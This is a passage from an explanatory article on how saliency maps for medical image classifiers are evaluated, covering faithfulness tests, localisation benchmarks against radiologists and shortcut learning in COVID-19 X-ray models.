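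ROAR, though, tests a new network, not the one that produced the map. A pneumonia model might rely entirely on a hospital's marker letters, and a map might correctly highlight them. After the tester removes the letters, a new network could learn to recognise infected lung instead and be just as accurate. The map would then score poorly on ROAR despite being faithful. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, which is why they tested several percentages.

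### Holes that give away the answer

The shape of the removed area can also help the new network. If the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, removing the area a good map highlights leaves a hole where the object was, and the new network can use the hole's position to answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on the shapes of the holes alone. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80% accuracy with one method's holes, compared with 85% for a network that had the full pictures.

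Their alternative, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), disguises missing pixels by filling each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours and then adding a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Since neighbouring pixels may be missing too, the software solves for all the missing values together.

ROAD's filling made the results much more consistent. A good method should do well whether the tester removes the most important pixels first or the least important. With a fixed filling colour, the two orders' rankings of eight methods were unrelated (a correlation of −0.01), but with ROAD's filling the correlation was 0.61. The rankings with and without retraining also became similar, so ROAD skips the retraining. Testing one method took Rong and colleagues 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

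Filling in the removed pixels has a weakness with small lesions. If a map marks only scattered pixels of a lung nodule, the software can restore much of the nodule from the neighbouring pixels that remain.

Both tests also favour blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed 90% of the pixels from photographs of birds, without using a heat map to choose them, and retrained the network. Accuracy was 62% when they removed random single pixels, but 5% when they removed one random rectangle of the same total area. They then blurred real heat maps. Blurring can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

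Hooker and colleagues did not include Grad-CAM in their tests. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) later ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found that Grad-CAM was among the three best methods, while Integrated Gradients did poorly. Grad-CAM may have found more important regions, but its maps are also smooth, which would raise its ROAR score either way.

### Seven methods on breast MRI

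In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) checked whether these problems affect medical images. Their vision transformer classified 3D breast scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They ran deletion tests on 116 scans with seven kinds of map and four ways of removing a patch. Three replaced the patch with a fixed brightness. The fourth, attention masking, left the patch out of the transformer's attention calculations without replacing it.

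The table gives the deletion scores for random removal and three of the methods; lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout, a method for transformers, traces attention from layer to layer and weights it by the gradients.

| Map | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
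| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, even the best map was barely distinguishable from random removal, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. All three methods clearly beat random removal when attention masking was used instead. The black value lay far outside the normal brightness range, so the model's confidence probably collapsed regardless of which patches were removed first. A developer who tested only with black patches might have concluded that none of the maps was useful.

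The top two methods also changed order, with Grad-CAM slightly ahead on insertion and Gradient Attention Rollout slightly ahead when only the first 30% of the deletion steps counted, but both gaps were well within the margin of error. HiResCAM's weaker results don't contradict the proof that it is exact for some convolutional networks, because the proof doesn't cover this model.

Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking, which is sensible for transformers but isn't available for a convolutional network such as CheXNet. Their model was right only 57% of the time, and they tested one network on one task, so their ranking of the methods may not hold elsewhere. A faithfulness score means little unless the developer reports how the test removed pixels and what score random removal produced.

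### Why some rules lose the later layers

Experiments can show that a map does not depend on part of a network, and a simple example shows how this happens. Suppose each layer, working back from the score, turns a signal $(a, b)$ into $(2a + b,\; a + 2b)$. The calculation starts from $(1, 0)$ for one class and $(0, 1)$ for another. After one layer the signals are $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, which are easy to tell apart. After three they are $(14, 13)$ and $(13, 14)$, and after six $(365, 364)$ and $(364, 365)$. Once the software scales each map to its own maximum, the two maps are practically identical.

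The later layers determine the signal that enters the earlier ones, but repeated mixing with positive numbers erases the differences between classes. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf proved that this happens for a rule that sends signals back only through positive weights. Guided BackProp also uses negative weights, but it blocks negative signals, which has much the same effect. The ordinary gradient lets negative signals through, so it can distinguish the classes.

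In networks that end in a softmax, a gradient map could also highlight pixels that have no effect on the diagnosis. Srinivas and Fleuret, two machine learning researchers, pointed out that a softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. If the scores for "pneumonia" and "normal" are 4 and 1, the probability of pneumonia is 95%. If the network also added ten times the brightness of a corner pixel to both scores, their difference would still be 3. No prediction would change for any image, but the corner pixel's gradient for the pneumonia score would rise by 10, which could make the corner bright on the map.

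Taking the gradient of the difference between the two scores, or of the probability itself, avoids this problem. CheXNet doesn't have it, because its sigmoid turns a single score into a probability, so changing the score changes the prediction.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of tests for explanations, describes a check for maps that change too much. The tester changes the model's inputs in a way designed to leave its behaviour the same, so any change in the map counts against the method. Scrambling the weights, by contrast, reveals maps that change too little.

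### What adding up to the score can't tell you

Integrated Gradients and SHAP both satisfy completeness, so their values add up to a difference in score. They are also linear, meaning that if the score is a sum of separate effects, one per pixel, each pixel's value depends only on its own effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for many questions about a model, methods with these two properties can't be guaranteed to do better than guessing.

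A small example shows why. Suppose a corner pixel has a brightness of 0.5, the baseline is black (0), and the pixel's effect is simply added to the rest of the score. Here are four ways in which a model might use it:

| Effect on the score as the pixel brightens from 0 | Value in the map | Change in score if brightness rises to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily by 4 points per unit | 2 | +0.4 |
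| Rises to 2 at brightness 0.25, then stays there | 2 | 0 |
| Rises to 3 at 0.375, then falls by 8 points per unit | 2 | −0.8 |
| Rises to 2 at 0.25, then falls by 8 points per unit | 0 | −0.8 |

Every complete and linear method must give these values, because they are the pixel's effect at 0.5 minus its effect at 0. The map gives the pixel 2 points in each of the first three models, although brightening it raises the score in one, doesn't change it in another and lowers it in the third. In the last model the map gives the pixel no importance, although the score is sensitive to it.

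The theorem generalises this to any pair of behaviours near the real image. Suppose someone uses the map's value for a feature to decide whether the model responds to small changes in it. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting none, each for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

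A coin toss, with 0.5 for each, does equally well. The proof needs two main assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question.
- The models under consideration are flexible enough to behave in one way near the image and another way further off. Networks with ReLUs usually are.

This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on real networks. So Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on real datasets and tested whether the methods could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on tables of data, but they were also close to guessing on images. The image experiments changed one pixel at a time, and a single pixel matters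 less to a doctor than a large red patch. However, the theorem also extends to groups of features.

The theorem does not cover every question. These methods describe a linear model correctly, and for an extremely small change, the plain gradient is correct by definition. Questions about replacing a feature with the baseline also fall outside the theorem's assumptions. In the table, the map's value is exactly how much the score would drop if the corner pixel went black. That no longer holds when pixels interact, as in the earlier $x_1 x_2$ example.

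Grad-CAM and Guided BackProp also avoid this limit, but only because their maps aren't complete, which isn't a reason to prefer them. The most general way around the limit is to change the feature and run the model again, as many times as the question requires. Bilodeau and colleagues say that this simple approach can beat more complicated attribution methods once someone has stated exactly what they want to know.

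Other limits arise when features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels in an image usually are. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scoring each feature separately fails even for very simple functions when a single group of features is correlated, and proposes scoring groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof starts from the fact that equally good models can rely on different features. If retraining moves a model's reliance from one edge of a lesion to the other, a faithful ranking has to change too, even though the model is no better or worse.

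### Small changes, different maps

A map can also change when the network stays the same and the image barely changes, because gradients jump when ReLUs turn on or off. In the two-pixel network used earlier to compare gradients with Guided BackProp, the gradient is $(-1, 5)$ at $(1.01, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$ at $(1, 1.01)$. The score moves only from 3.99 to 4.03 and the probability stays at 98%, but the first pixel switches from evidence against the class to evidence for it.

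Bhusal and colleagues showed that, in a network with a single smooth layer, a gradient map can change more when the weights are larger and when the layer's response curves more sharply. Attackers can exploit the same weakness. Poolpol and colleagues cite two studies in which imperceptible changes to images altered saliency maps, and Adebayo and colleagues cite two earlier attacks on saliency methods.

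An unstable map can still be accurate. In the two-pixel example, both maps are correct gradients, and they differ because the network responds differently at the two points. But a doctor who sees one map would probably assume it also applies to a nearly identical scan.

Different methods also produce different maps of the same image. In the breast MRI study, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had similar faithfulness scores, but their maps of scans without lesions differed noticeably. Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. It becomes a problem when someone tries several methods and keeps the map that looks most convincing, because that selects for plausibility rather than faithfulness.

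### What passing a test means

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, says that sensitivity to the model's weights is necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. A program could use the network's weights as the starting point for a random number generator and draw the resulting noise as a map. The noise would change completely whenever the weights changed, so it would pass the sanity check without explaining anything.

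A map can also pass these tests while showing only part of what the model used. If a pneumonia model uses both the lung and a marker letter, a map that shows only the lung may still change when someone scrambles the model's weights, and deleting the lung from the image may still lower the model's confidence. Neither result would show that the map leaves out the letter.

A good deletion score supports the somewhat stronger claim that, on average over the test images, removing the highest-ranked regions in a particular way affected the model more than removing random ones. A developer could reasonably use the score to reject a method that does no better than random on the model being tested. But an average over 116 scans doesn't guarantee that the map of the next patient's scan is right.

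For that patient, someone could replace the highlighted region in several realistic ways and run the model each time. If the pneumonia score falls every time, the model's output depends on that region, at least for those replacements. If the score barely changes, the model may be using something else, or the same information may be available elsewhere in the image. Replacing other regions as well, alone and in combination, would help distinguish these two explanations.

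## Do highlighted regions match where the disease is?

Localisation is easier to test than faithfulness because researchers need only compare the map with an outline or box drawn by a radiologist, without knowing what the network used.

### Overlap, peaks and precision

Intersection over union (IoU), the usual measure of overlap, requires two shapes with definite edges. A heat map has no definite edges, so the researcher picks a cut-off and counts everything above it as highlighted. The pointing game needs no cut-off. An image counts as a hit if the map's highest point falls inside the expert's outline, and the hit rate is the share of images that are hits.

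The two measures can disagree. Suppose a lesion is a square of 10 by 10 pixels, and one map highlights a square of 40 by 40 pixels centred on it. The map's peak is in the middle, so it scores a hit, but the two squares share just 100 of the 1,600 pixels they cover together, so the IoU is 0.06. A second map highlights a square the same size as the lesion, but six pixels to the right of it. The two squares share 40 of the 160 pixels they cover together, so the IoU is 0.25, but the map's peak is one pixel outside the lesion, so it scores a miss.

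*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) shows a real example, a map of fluid around a lung that scored a hit with an IoU of only 0.078.

Precision and recall suit small lesions better than AUROC does. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outline that the map highlights. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) combines them over every possible cut-off, and a perfect score is 1. For example, an X-ray of 10,000 pixels might have a lesion of 100 pixels, and a map might highlight 1,000 pixels, including the whole lesion, without ranking the lesion above the rest of the highlighted area. The AUPRC would be about 0.10 because nine-tenths of the highlighted area is healthy, but the AUROC would still be about 0.95 because the map leaves 9,000 healthy pixels blank.

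### Eight methods and a fixed picture

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, smoothed Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, Guided BackProp, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI. They trained classifiers on two public chest X-ray collections, one of 10,675 images with outlines of collapsed lungs and one of 14,863 images with boxes around pneumonia.

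They compared the maps with two references. The weaker one was an "average mask", the mean of all the experts' marks in the training and validation images, which is the same for every patient. The stronger one was a network trained on the experts' marks to find the disease. The table shows the AUPRC for Inception v3, the classifier whose maps did better on the collapsed lungs.

| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
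|---|---|---|
| Worst map (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best map (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to localise | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only method that beat the average mask. A doctor using any of the other seven to look for the disease would have done at least as well, on average, with a fixed picture of where it usually occurs. The comparison with the localisation networks is uneven because the classifiers learned only from whole-image labels, but it shows that the X-rays contained enough information to do much better.

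Arun and colleagues also made maps from untrained networks. Integrated Gradients and Guided BackProp located pneumonia about as well with an untrained network as with a trained one, and both smoothed methods did better with the untrained one. Any accuracy these four methods had in locating pneumonia probably didn't come from what the classifier had learned.

The study had three more criteria. The first was the sanity check of replacing the network's weights with random numbers. The second was repeatability, which is how similar the maps are from two separately trained networks of the same design. The third was reproducibility, which is how similar they are from networks of different designs. The pass mark for repeatability and reproducibility was a similarity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

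| Methods that passed, out of eight | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Locates disease better than the average mask | 1 | 1 |
| Changes enough when the weights are random | 3 | 6 |
| Repeatability above 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Reproducibility above 0.5 | 0 | 3 |

No method passed all four tests on either collection. XRAI's maps matched the location of disease best, but they failed the randomisation test on both collections, so they were among the maps that depended least on the network's weights.

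Guided BackProp passed that test on both collections, although it had failed on photographs. This may be because the test was easier to pass with chest X-rays. A method passed if randomising the weights changed its map at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray did. Chest X-rays look much alike, so a method that partly redraws the image will produce similar maps for different patients, and even a small change from randomising the weights could be enough to pass.

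The repeatability and reproducibility results are weaker evidence against the methods, since equally good networks can rely on different features. Arun and colleagues accept that maps from different networks need not match, but consider some consistency desirable.

### Radiologists as the yardstick

Radiologists don't agree perfectly on where a lesion ends, so an IoU of 1 is an unrealistic target. Saporta and colleagues therefore measured how closely radiologists match each other. Two radiologists drew reference outlines for ten findings on chest X-rays from Stanford, and three others marked the same images independently. Part of the resulting dataset, CheXlocalize, is public, and later studies have relied on it heavily.

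Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 was generally the best of the seven methods tested. The others were Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT and Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation. The main comparison used only X-rays on which the model had correctly reported the finding, so wrong diagnoses didn't lower the maps' scores. Even so, Grad-CAM's average IoU was 26.6% lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% lower.

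The gap was widest for lung lesions, where the IoU was 76.2% lower. Grad-CAM generally did worse on findings that were small, elongated or irregular. When a finding appeared in several places, the map often merged them into one large patch. The model classified tubes and other devices well, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the peak of the map landed on the device only 36% of the time.

Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis (collapsed areas of lung) and consolidation (areas of lung filled with fluid or other material), but its hit rate was never significantly higher than theirs. The size of the radiologists' outlines may partly explain the difference in IoU. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, found that the three radiologists' outlines typically covered only 68% of the area of the reference outlines, which reduces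 IoU even when an outline is in the right place.

Saporta and colleagues also found that the overlap tended to be better when the model was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 across all findings. They suggest that maps may be safer to use alongside confident positive predictions. However, this analysis included false alarms, where there was no disease to overlap with, so some of the correlation may only mean that confident predictions were more often right.

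Saliency maps have similar limits outside chest X-rays. In *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024) applied the same four criteria as Arun and colleagues to six methods on X-rays of the arm, shoulder and hand. The abnormalities included fractures, arthritis and surgical hardware. AUPRC ranged from 0.438 for SmoothGrad to 0.590 for XRAI, while three radiologists averaged 0.816. Five of the six methods, this time including XRAI, passed the randomisation test, but again none met all four criteria.

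### How much of the score is anatomy?

The gap persists in newer work. Chapagai and colleagues report a Grad-CAM hit rate of at most 0.575, compared with 0.888 for radiologists. Results were worse in 3D scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability* (2025), a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps and judged that 37 highlighted the right slice and none pointed to the core of the lesion.

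General-purpose chatbots also located disease less accurately than radiologists in 2025. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) laid a grid over CheXlocalize images, gave each model a finding that was present and prompted it to pick the cell where the finding was most prominent. Across nine findings, GPT-5 averaged a hit rate of 49.7%, compared with 59.9% for Grad-CAM, 80.1% for radiologists and 11.9% for random guessing. The test measured how well a model can locate a finding it has been given, so the results don't explain how the model would have reached a diagnosis.

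That study's results for an enlarged heart cast doubt on hit rates in general. The older GPT-4 consistently chose cells in the centre of the image and was right 89.1% of the time, while GPT-5 varied its answers more and was right 72.0% of the time. The heart is always near the middle, so a model can score well on this finding while making very little use of the patient's image.

Qiu measured how much of a heat map's score comes from such regularities. Qiu drew a box around the highlighted region and compared it with control boxes of the same size that were shifted, placed at random, or centred in the image. A map passed for a finding only if its own box did significantly better than the best of these three controls. On ChestX-ray14, the collection behind CheXNet, the best control box was right for every enlarged heart, so Qiu excluded that finding. CAM and Grad-CAM passed for two to four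 of the remaining seven findings, depending on the network and the measure. On CheXlocalize they passed for two or three of eight to ten findings. Radiologists passed for four to seven of seven or eight findings, so the test is demanding but possible to pass.

The cut-off also affects the score. At the usual cut-off of half the map's range, CAM's boxes typically covered 5.9 times the area of the expert's box. A box that large can't have an IoU above 1/5.9, or 0.17, even if it is perfectly centred. When Qiu raised the cut-off to three-quarters, the boxes shrank to about 1.5 times the expert's area. The share with an IoU of at least 0.1 rose from 53% to 59%, while the share with at least 0.5 fell from 14% to 6%. The maps were the same, so two papers can correctly report quite different accuracy for one method if they use different cut-offs.

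### When the map misses the lesion

A poor localisation score is strong evidence that a map is a poor guide to where the disease is, but much weaker evidence that the map is unfaithful to the classifier. If a classifier detects collapsed lungs by their chest drains, a faithful map would highlight the drain. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that much of the drain may lie outside the expert's outline, so this map would score lower on their test.

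Saporta and colleagues note that three combinations lead to the same poor localisation score: a flawed model with a faithful map, a sound model with an unfaithful map, or a flawed model with an unfaithful map. Heat maps are meant to reveal the first. The second is their "nightmare scenario", in which developers reject a working model because its map is wrong. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, a news article reprinted from Harvard Medical School News, quotes Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the study's leaders, as saying that the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate a model's individual decisions.

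Hiding the lesion is a more direct test of whether a model relies on it. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, did this with CheXagent, a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. They covered the area inside the radiologist's box, then a random area of the same size, and compared how far the model's preference for its original answer fell. On the VinDr-CXR dataset, hiding the marked area had a clearly larger effect, suggesting that the model relied on the marked disease. On the PadChest dataset, the difference was indistinguishable from zero, so there was no detectable reliance.

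### When the map lands on the lesion

Many papers treat a well-placed map as evidence that the model is sound. *Explainable Two-Stage Xception-Swin Transformer Learning for Body-Part-Aware Fracture Detection in Musculoskeletal X-Rays* (2026) concludes from maps on sensible anatomy that the network learned real signs of fracture and not shortcuts. Its evidence is stronger than most because occlusion maps highlighted the same regions, which suggests that those regions did affect the output. But a plaster cast covers the same part of the wrist as the fracture, so hiding that area can't show which of the two the network used. *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection* (2026) is more careful. It had no expert outlines to compare its maps with, and it warns that maps on plausible anatomy may reflect normal structures or artefacts.

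A map can also land on the lesion for reasons that have nothing to do with the classifier. Qiu demonstrated this with a method called PACE. It multiplies the CAM map by a second map, from a separate network that has never seen a diagnosis. The second map marks patches that look unusual compared with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays. Qiu tested faithfulness much as Grad-CAM's developers had, by covering patches of the image and correlating the changes in the class score with each map. These are the results for DenseNet-121:

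| Map | Boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 | Correlation with the effect of covering patches |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 53% | 0.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 57% | 0.20 |
| PACE | 64% | 0.15 |

Methods that located the disease better produced maps that reflected the classifier less. PACE located disease best, but its lead disappeared when Qiu used a different rule for turning maps into boxes. It ranked last for faithfulness to the classifier on all three networks Qiu tested, and again on CheXlocalize, which makes sense because half of the PACE map comes from a network that plays no part in the diagnosis.

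Sadanandan and Behzadan found a similar split between where heat maps point and what affects the answer in MedGemma, another model that answers questions about medical images. Its heat maps show attention, or how strongly the model weights each image patch when it produces an answer. Additional training raised the maps' hit rate on CheXlocalize from 7.2% to 42.9%, compared with 37.5% for Grad-CAM on a chest X-ray classifier. On PadChest, the correlation between a patch's attention and the effect of hiding it was −0.10 before the additional training and −0.17 after it, so patches with more attention tended to matter slightly less. A radiologist comparing the maps from before and after training would probably have concluded that the model had started to use the right parts of the image.

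### Training for better-placed maps

Developers might try to fix misplaced maps by training networks whose maps are better placed. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested whether this also makes the maps more faithful. They trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumour, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients.

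The training method, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency, randomly crops and flips each image. It then compares the Grad-CAM map of the altered image with the original map after the same cropping and flipping. The network does better in training if these two maps resemble each other more than they resemble the maps of other images. With $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ as the ordinary classification error and $L_{\mathrm{CGC}}$ as the penalty for inconsistent maps, training minimises

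$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + 0.25\,L_{\mathrm{CGC}}$$

The formula doesn't include the tumour outlines, so any improvement in localisation is a by-product of consistency. Akter and colleagues compared this network with an ordinary one in five rounds, each time testing on patients whose data hadn't been used to train either network.

| | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
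| Hit rate | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of map inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region-removal score (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation measures improved, the hit rate by about a third. Of the three faithfulness measures, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The changes of 0.05 were smaller than the typical variation between the five rounds, so they are weak evidence in either direction. Faithfulness may have improved slightly, but the better placement of the maps is no reason to assume that it did. Since the two columns describe different networks, a change in a deletion score may partly reflect how each network reacts to damaged images.

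Both networks correctly identified more than 94% of pituitary tumours, yet the peak of the map fell inside the tumour only 7% of the time with ordinary training and 13% with consistency training. Earlier research on the same collection had shown that a model can predict the tumour type without using the tumour itself, from clues such as the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice. Akter and colleagues did not establish whether their networks used these clues. If the networks did, a map that missed the tumour showed what they used more faithfully than one that highlighted it, and moving the highlight onto the tumour without changing what they used would have hidden their reliance on these clues.

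## What did Grad-CAM maps of infected lungs show about COVID-19 classifiers?

Early in the pandemic, scientists built thousands of AI systems to identify COVID-19 on chest X-rays and CT scans, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Many developers reported accuracies well over 90%. Some also published a few heat maps with a red patch over the lungs and took the patch as evidence that the network had found the infection.

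*An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence*, one of the more careful papers, reported an AUROC of 0.925 on internal test images and 0.839 and 0.798 on two external sets. Its model was more accurate than the average of seven radiologists, and according to the paper, Grad-CAM "illustrated that the model recognized lung lesions". In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021) describe an equally confident CT study, which claimed both robust results and "a convincing explanation" of them.

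The argument from a red patch on the lungs to a sound classifier needs four premises:

1. The printed maps are typical of the model's maps.
2. The maps are faithful, so the model's output depended on the highlighted part of the lung.
3. The model used signs of infection there, and not some other property of the picture.
4. Nothing outside the highlighted area mattered much.

Grad-CAM's general weaknesses are already reason to doubt the second and fourth premises. COVID-19 classifiers are an especially good test of the premise about infection, because a network trained on this data could use the lungs to classify an image correctly without detecting any disease.

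### One source for the sick, another for the healthy

X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce in 2020, so developers often took the positive images from one public collection and the negative ones from another. The positives might come from journal figures and websites, and the negatives from a single American hospital. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) examines a similar comparison, between 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients and 1,069 X-rays of other pneumonias taken before COVID-19 emerged. With data like this, any feature that reveals an image's source, such as the style of the marker letters, the make of the scanner or the file compression, also reveals its label.

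Zech, Badgeley and colleagues had measured this danger before the pandemic in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They trained the same type of network as CheXNet on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones.

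Suppose a model ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the same high score and every NIH X-ray the same low one. Let $p$ be the share of pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai, and $q$ the share of the other X-rays that come from NIH. A random pneumonia case outranks a random other case if the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. If both come from the same hospital they tie, which counts as half. The AUROC is therefore

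$$pq + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p(1-q) + (1-p)q\big] = \frac{p+q}{2}$$

Here $p$ is about 0.91 and $q$ is about 0.80, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test images. If every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, as in many COVID-19 datasets, $p$, $q$ and the AUROC are all 1.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. They also trained a series of pneumonia networks, varying the pneumonia rate in the training images from each hospital while keeping the overall rate at 5%. They tested these networks on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and on X-rays from Indiana.

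| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied their training data. On the Indiana X-rays, all four unbalanced versions did worse than the balanced one. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but the results from the training hospitals are enough to show that the networks used the difference between the hospitals.

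Using data from a single hospital doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from the emergency department or the inpatient wards, where pneumonia was more common. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

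The researchers also drew class activation maps for the network that recognised hospitals. The corners of the image and the metal tokens that mark the patient's left or right side contributed strongly. But on average, 36 of the 49 cells in the grid were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, and the tokens stood out only after the researchers subtracted the average from each map. The maps show that cells over the lungs can contain evidence about the hospital, but this evidence may not come from the lung tissue itself, since each cell of this network can depend on the whole X-ray.

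Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A critic evaluation of methods for COVID-19 automatic detection from X-ray images*, blacked out the centre of each X-ray, which hid most of the lungs, and trained networks on what was left. The results were similar to those with whole X-rays, so a high score on such data is no evidence that a network has detected an infection. This doesn't prove that the published networks ignored the lungs, because a network given the whole image may use them.

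### Swapping the markers

DeGrave and colleagues investigated what the COVID-19 networks had learned. They trained DenseNet-121 on a dataset like those in the published papers. The dataset's 408 positive X-rays came from a repository of images from publications and websites, and its negatives came from ChestX-ray14, which was also used to train CheXNet. They assembled a second dataset from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positive X-rays from several hospitals and 96,270 negative ones from a single hospital.

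The networks did very well on new X-rays from the first dataset but lost half their performance on the Spanish ones. (If an AUROC of 0.5 counts as no performance, that would be a drop from nearly 1 to about 0.75.) Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on test images from that dataset and poorly on the first dataset, so taking all the images from one region hadn't removed the problem.

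DeGrave and colleagues tested two other explanations for the drop. The first was that large networks might be especially prone to learning quirks of the data, but a simpler network and a logistic regression showed the same drop. The second was that the task might have changed, since journals tend to print X-rays with obvious disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But the drop remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

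They then drew saliency maps with Expected Gradients, using COVID-negative training images as the baselines. Some of the maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows added for publication, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. On one positive X-ray the map was brightest in the bottom corners, and on another it highlighted only the diaphragm. Janizek told the university's Allen School (2021) that such a system might appear to work well on a few X-rays, and that the problems became clear only across many images. Three or four good maps in a paper are therefore weak evidence that such maps are typical.

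The researchers also looked for shortcuts by training generative adversarial networks, in which one network creates images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. One image-creating network learned to turn COVID-negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and another learned the reverse. Converting an image and then converting it back had to restore the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes.

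The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. They also added and removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The altered images reliably fooled the classifiers, so the changes must have included features that the classifiers used. But the generators changed the lungs and markers at the same time, so this result can't show how much each mattered.

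To isolate the markers' effect, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray without changing the rest of either image. In another test, they moved the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive ones. As a control, they made 1,000 similar changes with random patches of the same size. They measured the effects in log odds, which are the same as the class score for a network like this.

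| Edit | Change in class score | Effect on the model's odds of COVID-19 | Random edits with a larger effect, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray gets the negative one's marker | −5.63 | divided by about 280 | 0 |
| Negative X-ray gets the positive one's marker | +13.85 | multiplied by about 1 million | 4 |
| Negative X-ray's shoulders move to the top corners | +6.57 | multiplied by about 710 | 4 |

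A change of 13.85 would raise an X-ray's score from −7 to 6.85, and the probability from 0.1% to 99.9%, even though the lungs were the same. The control used random patches because pasting anything into an X-ray might disturb a network. The markers had a much larger effect than almost any random patch, so the disturbance alone can't explain the result.

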